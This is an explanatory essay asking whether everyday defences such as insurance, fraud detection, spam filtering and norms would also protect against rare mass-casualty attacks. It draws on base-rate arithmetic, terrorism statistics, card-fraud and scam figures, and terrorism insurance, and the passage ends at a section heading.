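# Can the defences that contain everyday misuse prevent catastrophic misuse?

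## The question, and why everyday defences might fail against mass-casualty attacks

Some people will misuse any widely used technology, and most of them do limited harm. Nuisance-level misuse, such as spam, card fraud and petty abuse on websites, happens all the time but does little damage in any single instance. Catastrophic misuse is rare and deliberate, and could kill many people or cause comparable damage in one event. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were of this kind, and the release of a dangerous pathogen would be too.

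Societies cope fairly well with everyday misuse of technologies such as email and payment cards. They rely on resilience mechanisms, which absorb, limit or repair harm while leaving in place the technology that makes the harm possible. One side in the dispute over advanced AI treats this past resilience as a reason for confidence. That confidence depends largely on whether the same mechanisms, perhaps with more funding, would also enable a society to cope with the rare attack that kills thousands.

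### Four mechanisms and where they act

Insurance acts after the harm. Many people each pay a small premium, and the insurer compensates the few who suffer a loss, so that it doesn't ruin them. An insurer can also refuse to cover a shop that has no locks. A reputation system, such as the seller ratings on an online marketplace, shows strangers how someone has behaved before, so a seller who cheats one buyer can lose the next hundred. An abuse team finds, investigates and removes malicious users of a service. It works from complaints and logs, and learns something from each case about what the next one will look like. Norms are the least visible of the four defences. Most people who could send a stranger abuse or drive home drunk don't, and few of them work out the penalty first.

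*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts responses like these using a scheme written for AI that fits other technologies well enough. It divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, a user does something dangerous with it, an initial harm follows, and that harm has further effects. Society can step in at each of the last three. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder, or less worthwhile to the person considering it. Defence reduces the initial harm if the dangerous use happens, and remedy reduces the further effects if the initial harm happens. The paper's running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive emails tailored to the recipient. A company can keep its staff's contact details out of reach (avoidance), train staff to spot the emails (defence), and keep some false documents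 on its servers so that a thief cannot trust what he has stolen (remedy).

Insurance is a remedy, and *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay in which one of the paper's authors explains the scheme, uses it as an example. Norms belong under avoidance. The same essay lists changed norms on drink-driving among the adaptations that helped road deaths to fall from about 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing. Reputation systems also belong mostly under avoidance because they deter cheating, though a bad rating is also a defence when it warns off the next victim.

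Abuse teams are harder to classify because their work falls into several categories. Bernardi and colleagues class the removal of customers who break the rules as control over who gets access to a capability, which comes before all three kinds of adaptation. But stopping a fraudulent message before it arrives is defence, and the prospect of losing an account is avoidance. Punishment counts as avoidance even though it comes after the act, because its main use is to deter people, which only works on those who expect to be around to face it.

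When the harm is mass death, remedies can do less, so avoidance and defence have to prevent far more of the harm than they do against card fraud. For a terrorist cyberattack on critical infrastructure, the remedies that Bernardi and colleagues suggest are compensation schemes, redundancy such as backup power for hospitals, and plans for rapid repair. These could save many lives after the initial attack, but they can't help the people it has already killed.

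### The argument for a gap

The case for expecting everyday defences to fail against mass-casualty attacks goes like this.

1. Everyday defences keep harm tolerable because five conditions hold. Attacks are frequent enough to learn from. Losses are reversible. False alarms, meaning alerts about someone or something harmless, are cheap. Attackers want profit and come back for more. Losses are independent of one another.
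2. Catastrophic misuse meets none of the five conditions.
3. Where the conditions that made a defence work are absent, its past success is no reason to expect it to work.
4. So success against nuisance-level misuse is no reason to expect protection against catastrophic misuse.

The first condition matters most to abuse teams. A team that sees ten thousand cases a month can write a rule, test it for a week and discard it if it fails. Nobody can improve a defence against mass-casualty attacks this way, because there are too few cases to test it on.

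A loss is reversible to the degree that someone can undo it or fully compensate for it afterwards. A bank, for example, can refund stolen money in full. In *Our Security Models Will Never Work* (2013), the security technologist Bruce Schneier makes a related point about how societies mostly leave dangerous objects in circulation and punish the people who do harm with them. Letting people own baseball bats and arresting those who use them in a riot works only if society can tolerate the occasional riot. As technology gives small groups more destructive power, this policy works in fewer and fewer cases. Schneier thinks resilience is the best answer available, but doubts that it can do more than gain time.

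Reputation systems and account bans work by putting future profit at risk. They can deter a thief who wants to keep making money, but not someone who plans to die in the attack, because that person has no future dealings to lose.

Insurers rely on claims being largely independent of one another. Suppose an insurer has a million policies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 10,000 a year, give or take a hundred or so, and can set a premium with confidence. If a single cause triggers every claim together, the expected number is still 10,000 a year, but on average ninety-nine years in a hundred will have no claims and one will have a million. Few insurers could survive that year, however much experience they had from the quiet ones.

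Premise 2 is too absolute, because the differences are of degree. For instance, terrorist organisations often attack more than once, and money helps bereaved families. But most of the dispute is about premise 1 and how much rarity hinders a defender.

### Card fraud and terrorism

The oldest parts of the argument come from a dispute over data mining after September 2001. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) defines data mining as searching data for previously unknown patterns and using them to predict future outcomes. Schneier describes the US Defense Department's Total Information Awareness programme as a plan to gather as much data as possible about everyone and search it for signs of terrorist plots. Congress withdrew the programme's funding in 2003, but similar projects continued elsewhere in government.

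Schneier (2005), in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, argued that such projects could not succeed because data mining works best with a well-defined profile to search for, a reasonable number of attacks per year and false alarms that do little harm. (The 2005 date on his website looks like a slip, since the essay mentions a press report of February 2006.) Schneier (2007), in *How to Not Catch Terrorists*, listed these as numbered requirements. Card fraud meets all of them. Many thieves shop alike, buying luxury goods and things that are easy to resell, and a false alarm leads only to a phone call that the cardholder rarely resents. Terrorist plots are few and differ from one another, and a false alarm sends police after an innocent person. Schneier wanted human investigators to decide whom to look into and to direct the computers, the reverse of the proposed programmes.

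Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued most forcefully that terrorist attacks are too rare for a model to learn from. Companies train models to detect card fraud on many thousands of known frauds a year, but there are only one or two major terrorist incidents every few years, each planned and executed differently. Jonas and Harper thought that simply flagging anyone whose behaviour is unusual might do worse than searching at random, because terrorists could defeat it by acting as normally as possible.

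Jonas and Harper favoured subject-based analysis, which starts from a known suspect and traces links to others, over pattern-based analysis, which starts from statistics and looks for people who match. They held that the leads officials already had before September 2001 would have been enough to give investigators a chance of disrupting the plot.

The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) took a milder version of the same view. It said data mining had been useful for spotting consumer fraud but was less helpful against terrorism, because so little is known about which patterns indicate it.

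These papers are all about detection, and mostly about one method of it. They don't show that insurance or professional norms must fail against a mass-casualty attack. The five-condition argument extends their reasoning to a much wider set of defences, and that extension needs its own support.

### What rarity does to a detector

The strongest part of the case is arithmetical. A detector can make two mistakes. It can raise a false alarm, or it can let a real attack through, which is a missed attack. How often an alert is right depends on both error rates and also on the base rate, the share of all cases examined that are real attacks. Bayes' rule combines the three. In words, the chance that an alert is right equals the true alerts divided by all alerts, true and false. In symbols, with A for "this case is a real attack" and F for "the detector flags it":

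P(A | F) = P(F | A) × P(A) / [ P(F | A) × P(A) + P(F | not A) × P(not A) ]

Schneier assumed a very good detector, one that catches 99.9 per cent of real attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless cases. We can apply it first to payment cards. Schneier put the number in the United States at 900 million, of which thieves misuse about 1 per cent each year. The formula gives the share of alerts that are right as 0.999 × 0.01 divided by (0.999 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99), or 0.50, so the bank stops one thief for every two phone calls it makes.

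For terrorism, Schneier assumed a trillion events a year, which is about ten emails, calls, purchases or the like per American per day, with ten real plots among them. That is a base rate of 1 in 100 billion. The detector still catches practically all ten plots, but it also flags 1 per cent of the harmless events, which is ten billion, so only one alert in a billion is right. Police would have to investigate 27 million alerts a day to find about one plot a month. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in a million would still leave about 2,750 alerts a day, and a detector that strict would miss more of the real plots.

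The same rule is easier to follow as odds. An alert multiplies the prior odds of an attack by the ratio of the true alarm rate to the false alarm rate, here 0.999 to 0.01, or roughly 100. Odds of 1 to 99 therefore become about even, while odds of 1 to 100 billion rise only to about 1 to a billion.

Several commenters on the blog copy, *Data Mining for Terrorists*, objected that Schneier had counted cards in one case and events in the other. He should have compared card transactions with events, or cards with people. Suppose that each card is used for 100 purchases a year and that a thief makes five on each stolen one. Then one purchase in 2,000 is fraudulent and only about one alert in 21 is right, which a bank could probably still tolerate. Counting people makes detecting terrorists look less hopeless. Jonas and Harper cite a calculation by the law professor Jeffrey Rosen in which a 99 per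 cent accurate search of nearly 300 million Americans for the 19 hijackers of September 2001 flags about three million people. The table applies Schneier's detector throughout and adds an invented disease that Jonas and Harper use to make the same point.

| What the detector screens | Number screened | Real cases | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US payment cards, one year | 900 million | 9 million | 8.9 million | 1 in 2 |
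| Americans, for a disease that one in a thousand has | 300 million | 300,000 | 3 million | 1 in 11 |
| Americans, for the 19 hijackers | 300 million | 19 | 3 million | 1 in 160,000 |
| Events in the US, one year | 1 trillion | 10 | 10 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

The famous figure of a billion should not be treated as a measurement, since most of it comes from the choice of unit. A gap remains whichever unit is used, and even one alert in 160,000 is unworkable if each alert requires an investigation.

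By the same arithmetic, screening works better in a population with a higher base rate. In *Data Mining for Killers*, Jennifer Granick compared the hunt for terrorists with a Philadelphia project to predict which people on probation would commit murder. About one in a hundred people in that group would kill, whereas only one in millions of Americans is a terrorist, and the modellers had many past murders to learn from. For those two reasons, Granick expected the city to improve its odds, but she warned against applying the result to terrorism.

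### Why typical attacks are a poor guide to the worst

Rarity and the enormous spread in the size of attacks both make it hard for a defender to learn from experience. Heavy-tailed severity means that a few events account for much of the total harm. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, found this pattern in a database of attacks worldwide since 1968. The 9,101 fatal attacks killed an average of 4.35 people each. The deadliest, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749, about 7 per cent of all the deaths in the record.

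For attacks that kill about a dozen people or more, the figures fit a power law in which the frequency of attacks that kill x people is proportional to x^−α, with α close to 2.4. On such a curve, attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are only about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100. Human height does not follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues calculate that if it did, with roughly today's average, 10,000 Americans would be as tall as a giraffe and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

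A defender who has watched thousands of attacks, most of which killed a handful of people, will therefore tend to prepare for small attacks rather than the rare ones that kill many. Statistical models can also underestimate the deadliest attacks. When Clauset and colleagues adapted a representative model of where terrorists strike to predict deaths, the worst attack it produced killed fewer than ten people. Taken literally, a power-law exponent below 3 means that the variance is infinite, so an insurer's estimate of the average loss per attack stabilises very slowly, even with many years of data.

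An attack as deadly as the one on New York in September 2001 was not especially unlikely, given the record of other attacks. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, removed the New York attack from the data, fitted a curve to the remaining large attacks and calculated the chance that at least one would have reached 2,749 deaths. They repeated this on 10,000 random resamplings of the record. With a power law, each deadly attack had about a 1 in 37,000 chance of killing at least that many people, which adds up to about 30 per cent over the 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. Other curves fitted the data about as well, and the full set of estimates ranged from 11 to 35 per cent.

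Small and large attacks seem to come from one distribution, and Clauset and colleagues see no reason why the large ones should need a different kind of explanation. This weakens the case for treating catastrophic attacks as a separate problem. Clauset and Woodard forecast the chance of at least one attack on the scale of September 2001 in the decade from 2012. It was 4 to 12 per cent with 400 deadly attacks a year worldwide, 19 to 46 per cent with 2,000, and 64 to 94 per cent with 10,000. If this analysis is right, whatever reduces the number of ordinary attacks also reduces the chance of a catastrophic one.

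The forecasts rest on the strong assumptions that attacks are independent of each other and that their distribution does not change. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013) recorded that discussants had questioned these assumptions and the modelling of extreme events. Drawing policy conclusions from the forecasts also requires assuming that a defence reduces attacks of every size by the same proportion. Schneier remarked that preventive measures keep dangerous technologies away from amateurs better than from professionals, which is a reason to doubt this. A defence that stops only amateurs could halve the number of attacks without preventing the worst ones. There is also little data on the weapons that cause the most worry, since only 19 of the 10,878 attacks that injured or killed anyone involved chemical or biological agents.

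### Does a defence need all five conditions?

Premise 1 combines five conditions, but it is hard to find a defence that needs all of them. Insurance needs losses that money can compensate and that do not all occur at once, but it depends little on whether the attacker returns. A reputation system can work after a single visible betrayal. A hospital's backup generator needs none of the five, because it does the same job after a storm as after a cyberattack. Detection methods also differ in what they need. The subject-based analysis that Jonas and Harper recommend requires a suspect to start from, but not a large number of past attacks. If a defence depends on only one or two of the conditions, the absence of the others does not show that it will fail.

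Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on security technology, made the objection in detail a month after Jonas and Harper published. In his Senate testimony, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (Taipale, 2007), he accepted that a single sweep of a whole population would produce mostly false alarms, but denied that anyone competent would build such a system. He proposed ways to work around the missing conditions. Terrorist attacks are rare, but the steps towards them include identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases, which are common enough to yield patterns. A defender can combine separate models for each kind of step. Red teams, groups of experts who plan attacks as an enemy would, can use training material published by terrorists to add patterns not seen in past attacks. Early false alarms can have little consequence if a match leads only to another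 automated check, and intrusive investigation is kept for the few cases that remain.

Screening in stages can greatly increase the share of alerts that are right. In Taipale's example, a 99.9 per cent accurate detector searches 300 million people for 3,000 terrorists. It flags 2,997 of them along with about 300,000 innocent people, so about one alert in a hundred is right. If everyone flagged is then screened by a second test of the same quality, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, 2,994 terrorists and about 300 innocent people remain flagged, so about nine alerts in ten are right.

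Repeated screening depends on the tests being unrelated. An innocent man whom the first test flags for his travel and his friends will probably be flagged by a second test that looks at the same things. In Schneier's example of ten plots among a trillion events, it would take five unrelated tests, each as good as his imaginary one, before one alert in eleven was right. Taipale offered a partial answer to missed attacks: investigators who find one member of a group can follow the links to others whom the screening missed. This works only if there is a group. Taipale thought that attacks large enough to threaten national security generally still required some organisation, but a person acting alone leaves far fewer links to follow.

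Germany had by then tried something like a staged search. After September 2001, police forces collected data on about 8.3 million people, according to Martina Kant's *Nothing doing?*, to look for "sleepers", terrorists living quietly until someone activated them. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* describes how police in one state, North Rhine-Westphalia, narrowed 5.2 million records to 11,004. They kept only men aged 18 to 40 who were Muslim, were or had been students, and came from a list of mainly Muslim countries. The states together sent about 32,000 records to the federal police, who compared them with further lists, such as holders of pilot's licences. By the date of the order, the search had not identified a single sleeper. The court ruled that such a search requires evidence of a specific danger, and that a general threat of terrorism is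 not enough.

The result fits the base-rate argument, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because there may have been no sleepers to find. The criteria also covered only who people were, not whether they had false papers or weapons, so the search left out the part of Taipale's design that was meant to replace the missing history of attacks. The German police did show that it is easy to narrow a population by a factor of several hundred, and that the people left may still all be innocent.

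Some defences avoid this problem because everyday incidents justify their funding and keep their staff in practice. The National Research Council gives the example of emergency reporting by hospitals, which improves care by detecting influenza and food poisoning promptly and would also alert officials to a chemical or biological attack. A false alarm leads to only a few extra tests. Because the warning comes only after people fall ill, such a system can limit the deaths from an attack but cannot prevent the first ones.

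## Card fraud and spam: defences that depend on reversible losses

Card fraud meets all five conditions that supposedly make everyday defences work, so it is hard to tell from card fraud alone which of them matters. Thefts where the bank cannot recover the money are more informative, because most of the other conditions still hold.

### One stolen card number

Suppose a thief buys a woman's card number from someone who hacked a shop, and uses it to order £132 worth of headphones online. The retailer's bank sends the payment request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card, which has about a second to approve or decline it. The issuing bank's software compares the purchase with the woman's past spending, uses details such as the device and delivery address, and produces a score that is in effect an estimate of the chance of fraud.

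The issuer can approve the payment, refuse it or ask for more proof, usually a one-time passcode sent to the customer's phone. The choice is mostly about money. If p is the chance of fraud, L the loss when a fraud goes through and c the cost of turning away a genuine customer, refusing makes sense when

p × L > (1 − p) × c

If L is £132 and c is, say, £5, the bank should refuse a payment once p passes about 3.6 per cent. Below that, it does better to let the payment through and accept an occasional theft. The same rule gives an odd result for terrorism. An alert from Schneier's imaginary detector is right one time in a billion. If the attack would kill 3,000 people and we price each death at $10 million, the rule justifies spending about $30 on the alert, which would pay for the bank's phone call but not for a police inquiry.

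In this case the score is low and the bank approves the purchase. The retailer ships the headphones. Some weeks later the woman finds the purchase on her statement and disputes it. Her bank refunds her, which British law generally requires by the end of the next working day.

Her bank can then start a chargeback, which reclaims the payment from the retailer's bank through the card network. The retailer's bank then takes the money from the retailer, which can contest this with evidence such as proof of delivery to the woman's own address. The network's rules broadly put the loss on whoever skipped a security step. If the retailer used the passcode check, the woman's bank usually pays. Otherwise the retailer does, and it also loses the goods and pays a dispute fee that ExpertSure, a business comparison site, puts at £20 to £50. Banks and retailers therefore both have a reason to pay for better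 checks.

Finally, the bank marks the payment as fraud and adds it to the training data for the next version of its detector. These records arrive slowly, and some are wrong. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, 2018) reports that investigators can check only a few alerts a day, so for most other payments the bank has to rely on whether the customer later complains. Some customers also dispute purchases they really made. But a bank with many thousands of confirmed frauds can train a useful detector despite some wrong labels.

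When a thief uses a woman's card to buy headphones, a chargeback moves the loss from her to a company that can bear it, but the thief keeps the headphones. "Reversible" can therefore mean that someone takes the money back from the thief, or only that someone else compensates the victim. The card system is very good at compensating victims, but it deprives the thief of the gain only if the bank or the retailer acts before the goods leave.

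### What card fraud costs

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade association of British banks, puts losses on British cards in 2025 at £594.9 million, or about 5.7p for every £100 spent. Banks stopped a further £1.33 billion, so thieves got about 30 per cent of what they tried to take. Worldwide losses in 2024 were $33.41 billion, according to the Nilson Report (2026), a card industry newsletter. That was 6.43 cents per $100, down from 6.58 cents the year before, according to its press release, which the Mammoth Times (2026) carried. Americans accounted for 26 per cent of the spending and 42 per cent of the losses, so losses were about 10 cents per $100 in the United States and 5 cents elsewhere.

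A card-fraud detector that misses 30 per cent of fraud still keeps losses to a fraction of what shops pay in card fees, but the same miss rate would be disastrous in airport security.

The number of card fraud cases in Britain roughly doubled between 2016 and 2025, from 1.8 million to 3.8 million, while total losses fell slightly. The average loss fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. Thieves have moved to wherever the defence is weakest. Chips made cards hard to copy, and losses to counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. Remote purchases with stolen card details now account for 71 per cent of losses. Banks responded to those with one-time passcodes, and criminals learned to trick customers into revealing the codes. The industry can keep adapting because it sees each new trick thousands of times and loses little on each occasion.

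### When nobody can recall the payment

In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal poses as a bank, seller, lover or investment adviser and persuades the victim to send money to an account the criminal controls. The bank sees its own customer, on their usual phone, confirming that the payment is genuine. The money can reach another account within minutes and another country soon afterwards.

British victims lost £576.4 million in this way in 2025, almost as much as thieves took from cards, but in only 248,000 cases, with an average loss of about £2,300. UK Finance's figures for cards and three common kinds of scam show how much of the money victims got back.

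| Type of fraud, Britain, 2025 | Total loss | Average loss per case | Returned to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | £594.9 million | £158 | Almost every case refunded |
| Purchase scams (goods never arrive) | £118.1 million | £671 | 78 per cent of the money |
| Romance scams | £39.2 million | £6,200 | 67 per cent |
| Investment scams | £221.5 million | £14,900 | 48 per cent |

In these four categories, victims recover a smaller share of their money where the average loss is larger, partly because they take longer to notice the fraud. A cardholder notices a strange purchase on the next statement, but someone who believes in an investment may keep paying for months. Victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average.

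The American figures look much worse, though they measure something different. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which is based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts reported losses at $20.9 billion. Investment fraud made up $8.6 billion of this, and complaints involving cryptocurrency, which overlap with it, made up $11.4 billion. Card and cheque fraud came to only $283 million, although the Nilson figures imply that Americans' card fraud losses were about $14 billion in 2024. People whose bank refunds a stolen payment have little reason to tell the FBI, so its complaints come disproportionately from people who could not get their money back.

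An ordinary bank transfer can sometimes be stopped if the victim reports it quickly. An FBI team asks the receiving bank to freeze the account. In 2025 it tried this in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of $1.16 billion, or 58 per cent. These were cases in which there was still money to freeze, and the amount frozen was only about 3 per cent of all losses reported that year.

The team also benefits when fraudsters reuse an account. In March 2025 a buyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to an account named in a fake email from a title company, and the team had the account frozen. In April a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank, alerted by the earlier case, queried the transfer, and the bank in Oregon recalled it.

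Victims of cryptocurrency theft have no receiving bank to call. On 21 February 2025, hackers stole nearly $1.5 billion in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, from the exchange Bybit. Coinspeaker's *FBI Confirms North Korean Hackers Behind Record $1.5 Billion Bybit Theft* reports that the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The network records every transfer publicly, so investigators could watch much of the money move. Two months later, they could still trace 69 per cent of the stolen funds but had frozen less than 4 per cent, according to figures from Bybit's chief executive published in ForkLog. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that investigators can freeze funds only at certain stages of the laundering, such as when the thieves exchange them for bitcoin, and that these chances pass quickly. By August 2026, Bybit had recovered about $48 million, or 3 per cent, and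 another $30 million was frozen, according to a company statement carried by AAP.

Bybit stayed open and covered the gap with loans from other exchanges, so its customers did not bear the loss. But the thieves kept nearly all the money, and United Nations experts monitoring sanctions have reported that North Korea uses stolen cryptocurrency to pay for its weapons programmes. Compensating the victims of an everyday crime does not limit what the criminals do with the proceeds.

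### Britain's compulsory refunds

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most people who fall for an authorised push payment scam. Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026 that no other country requires this. The victim's firm must normally pay up to £85,000 within five working days, and may deduct up to £100. It then recovers half from the firm that received the money. The rules don't cover international transfers or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and a firm can refuse customers who were very careless, unless they are vulnerable.

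Victims have clearly gained. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) found that firms refunded £316 million in the first eighteen months, or 88 per cent of the losses within the scheme. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the share refunded across a wider set of scams, including many that the scheme leaves out, rose from 54 to 65 per cent. It found no sign that people took less care because they expected a refund, but this has hardly been tested, since only 24 per cent of consumers in a January 2025 survey had heard of the policy.

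It is less certain whether the rules have reduced fraud. Frontier Economics estimated that the value of scams over Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfer system, fell by 21 per cent, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. But UK Finance recorded a 19 per cent rise in losses to authorised scams of all kinds between 2024 and 2025.

In its response to the evaluation, the association attributed the disagreement mainly to dates. It dates a scam by when a firm closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics dates it by when the victim paid and includes only scams reported within six months. Many investment scams take longer than that to be discovered, so the evaluation does not yet show whether the most costly kind of scam has declined.

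The best evidence that the rules reduced fraud is the pattern across firms. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their total transfers, cut that rate by between 52 and 94 per cent. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 per cent. This pattern would be expected if the new liability changed behaviour, since the worst firms had the most to lose. But firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to improve in the next regardless, and the rules applied to every firm at once, which left no comparison group. Chance alone is unlikely to explain falls this large, but how much the rules contributed is uncertain.

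Some criminals may have moved to international scams, which the scheme doesn't cover. Losses to those scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics put the scheme's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year. If the scheme caused all of the rise in international losses, and if scams not yet reported fell as much as the others, the range becomes a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million.

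A refund compensates the victim, but the criminals keep the money and the two firms split the loss. Before October 2024, a bank whose customer received stolen money generally owed the victim nothing. It now owes half, which gives it a reason to find and close the accounts that criminals use. Refunds therefore help prevent fraud, but only because there is a solvent company at each end of the payment and the sums are small enough for it to pay. These conditions matter a great deal for insurance against terrorism.

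### Why a leaky spam filter is enough

Spam usually causes no loss that needs refunding. An unread message takes up a second or two of its recipient's time, so a filter that misses one spam message in a hundred causes only minor annoyance. Spammers also have to send an enormous number of messages to make any money.

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how many messages spammers must send to make a sale. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of home computers that criminals had infected to send spam, and altered some of its messages so that the links led to a harmless copy of an online pharmacy. The copy recorded visitors and returned an error when they tried to pay. Out of nearly 350 million messages, about 10,500 led to a visit and 28 to an attempted purchase, or one attempted purchase per 12 million messages or so. The orders would have brought in $2,732,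 about $8 per million messages. The going rate for sending a million was then about $80, so the researchers suspected that Storm's operators were sending the spam for their own business.

With margins like these, a filter can be far from perfect and still do a lot of good. Halving the number of messages that get through roughly halves the sender's income without changing the costs. If the filter blocks enough messages, the campaign becomes unprofitable, even though millions still arrive.

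Sellers who advertise through spam also depend on the card system. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) followed the links in three months of spam and bought goods from the shops they led to. Three banks handled the payments for 95 per cent of the spam-advertised medicines, replicas and software in the study. A seller can replace a blocked web address within minutes, but finding another bank is slow and expensive, so the few banks were a much better target than the thousands of websites.

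*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) generalises the economic point to explain why most internet users come to no harm although many have terrible passwords. If someone's bank password is their dog's name, anyone who learns the name can rob them. But a criminal who wants to rob people this way must find out the names of a million dogs, and the few accounts that this would open aren't worth the effort. An attack on a whole population has to be profitable on average, so many attacks that would succeed never happen.

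This is good news for most users, but it is a poor guide to security against attackers who aren't after money. The owner of the dog was never well defended, and has no protection against an attacker who cares about that one account and is willing to spend a week on it.

### The message to John Podesta

On 19 March 2016 John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email disguised as a Google warning that someone had his password, with a link for changing it. An aide forwarded the email to the campaign's computer staff. One of them replied that it was "a legitimate email", and later told the *New York Times* that he had meant to write "illegitimate". His reply included the address of Google's real page, but someone clicked the link in the original message. Russian military intelligence officers stole more than 50,000 emails, according to the US indictment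 of July 2018, and WikiLeaks began publishing them a month before the election.

A spammer who sends one message has practically no chance of a sale. Here a single success was worth more to the attackers than a million pharmacy orders, and they did not need a bank to process payments. Nobody could reverse the harm, because published emails cannot be made private again. We cannot know whether their publication changed the result of the election.

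The message was one of many. Satter, Donn and Myers (2017), in the Associated Press investigation *Russia hackers pursued Putin foes, not just US Democrats*, found that the same group had aimed malicious links at about 4,700 Gmail accounts in a little over a year. The volume helped the attackers because, unlike a spammer, they needed only one message to succeed. If each of 100 messages has a 3 per cent chance of fooling its target, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 per cent. A filter that stops two-thirds of the messages would ruin a spammer but still leave these attackers with a 64 per cent chance of getting in.

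Some defences do work against a message like this, such as a physical security key that a user plugs in to log on. The key will not respond to a fake site even if the user is deceived. *Google: Security Keys Neutralized Employee Phishing* (Krebs, 2018) reported that none of Google's more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since the company began requiring keys in early 2017. The key's protection doesn't depend on the attacker's profits or on whether the damage can be repaired.

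### Is reversibility the hidden condition?

These cases suggest that everyday defences succeed where losses are reversible and fail where they aren't, but this rule is too simple for two reasons. If it held, everyday defences would fail against mass-casualty attacks, because deaths are irreversible.

Refunds make fraud bearable, so banks can approve doubtful payments and learn from their mistakes without ruining anybody. Card fraud in Britain costs about 5.7p per £100 spent. Scams over Faster Payments cost about 1.2p per £100 sent after the refund rules began, according to Frontier Economics. The comparison is rough, because Faster Payments carries many large transfers and the count leaves out scams that came to light late, but it does not suggest that reversibility reduces fraud.

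Road deaths are a harder case for the rule, because they are irreversible and have nevertheless fallen a great deal. Besides the changed norms on drink-driving, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* credits seat belts, airbags, crumple zones and speed limits. In the United States, deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency has recorded every fatal crash since 1975. These crashes are frequent enough for engineers to learn which designs kill people, and for officials to learn which laws work by comparing states that adopted them with states that didn't.

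The learning was slow, and more than 40,000 Americans a year died on the roads for most of the 1970s and 1980s. Society could keep learning because each crash killed only a few people. So learning seems to depend on failures being frequent and on each being small compared with what a society can survive. Reversibility is one way to keep them small. A pathogen that killed a million people would meet neither condition.

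The road comparison also understates the difficulty for defenders, because road hazards do not adapt to seat belts, whereas card thieves studied chips and passcodes and looked for ways round them. A defence against deliberate attack can stop working after it has proved effective, and when attacks are rare, nobody may notice until the next one succeeds.

But like the security key, seat belts protect whoever is wearing them without anyone having to predict which driver will crash, and engineers can test them on dummies before anyone depends on them. Good ventilation has some of the same advantages against an airborne pathogen. It would reduce the spread of influenza as well as of a germ released on purpose, and researchers could measure its effect on influenza every winter.

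## Terrorism insurance after September 2001

British banks can afford to refund scam victims because each loss is small compared with a bank's income. Insurers also promise to pay for losses, but often ones that would ruin the customer. After September 2001, most American insurers decided they could no longer cover terrorism.

### Pooling and its limits

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1,000 claim in a given year. It should expect to pay $100,000. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly total tends to stray from the average, is

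$1,000 × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $10,000

The insurer will therefore pay between $80,000 and $120,000 in about 19 years out of 20. If it instead sells a single policy with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 million claim, the expected cost is still $100,000, but the standard deviation is $100 million × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about $3.2 million.

With $130,000 to pay claims, the insurer would fall short about one year in 600 with the small policies and one year in 1,000 with the single large one. But the shortfall would usually be a few thousand dollars with the small policies and nearly $100 million with the large one. To be sure of paying a claim on the large policy, the insurer needs $100 million on hand every year. If investors want an extra 5 per cent a year for putting that money at risk, the policy has to cost over $5 million, more than fifty times the expected loss.

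Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, reduce this cost by holding many large risks at once, such as hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan. A thousand independent copies of the $100 million risk have an expected cost of $100 million and a standard deviation about as large, compared with 32 times the expected cost for one copy. So pooling can work even for rare, enormous losses, if there are enough independent risks and someone can estimate the odds.

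Even a slight correlation between claims makes an insurer's total losses much less predictable. If the claims on any two of n similar policies have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent claims. For the 10,000 small policies, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the standard deviation ten times larger, about $100,000, and selling more policies then hardly reduces the risk per policy. One bomb in a business district can damage dozens of buildings, injure the people working in them and close the surrounding shops, and one insurer may cover many of the people and businesses affected. The odds of an attack are also harder to estimate than those of a hurricane, because a terrorist can choose a target after studying its defences.

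### How Congress brought the cover back

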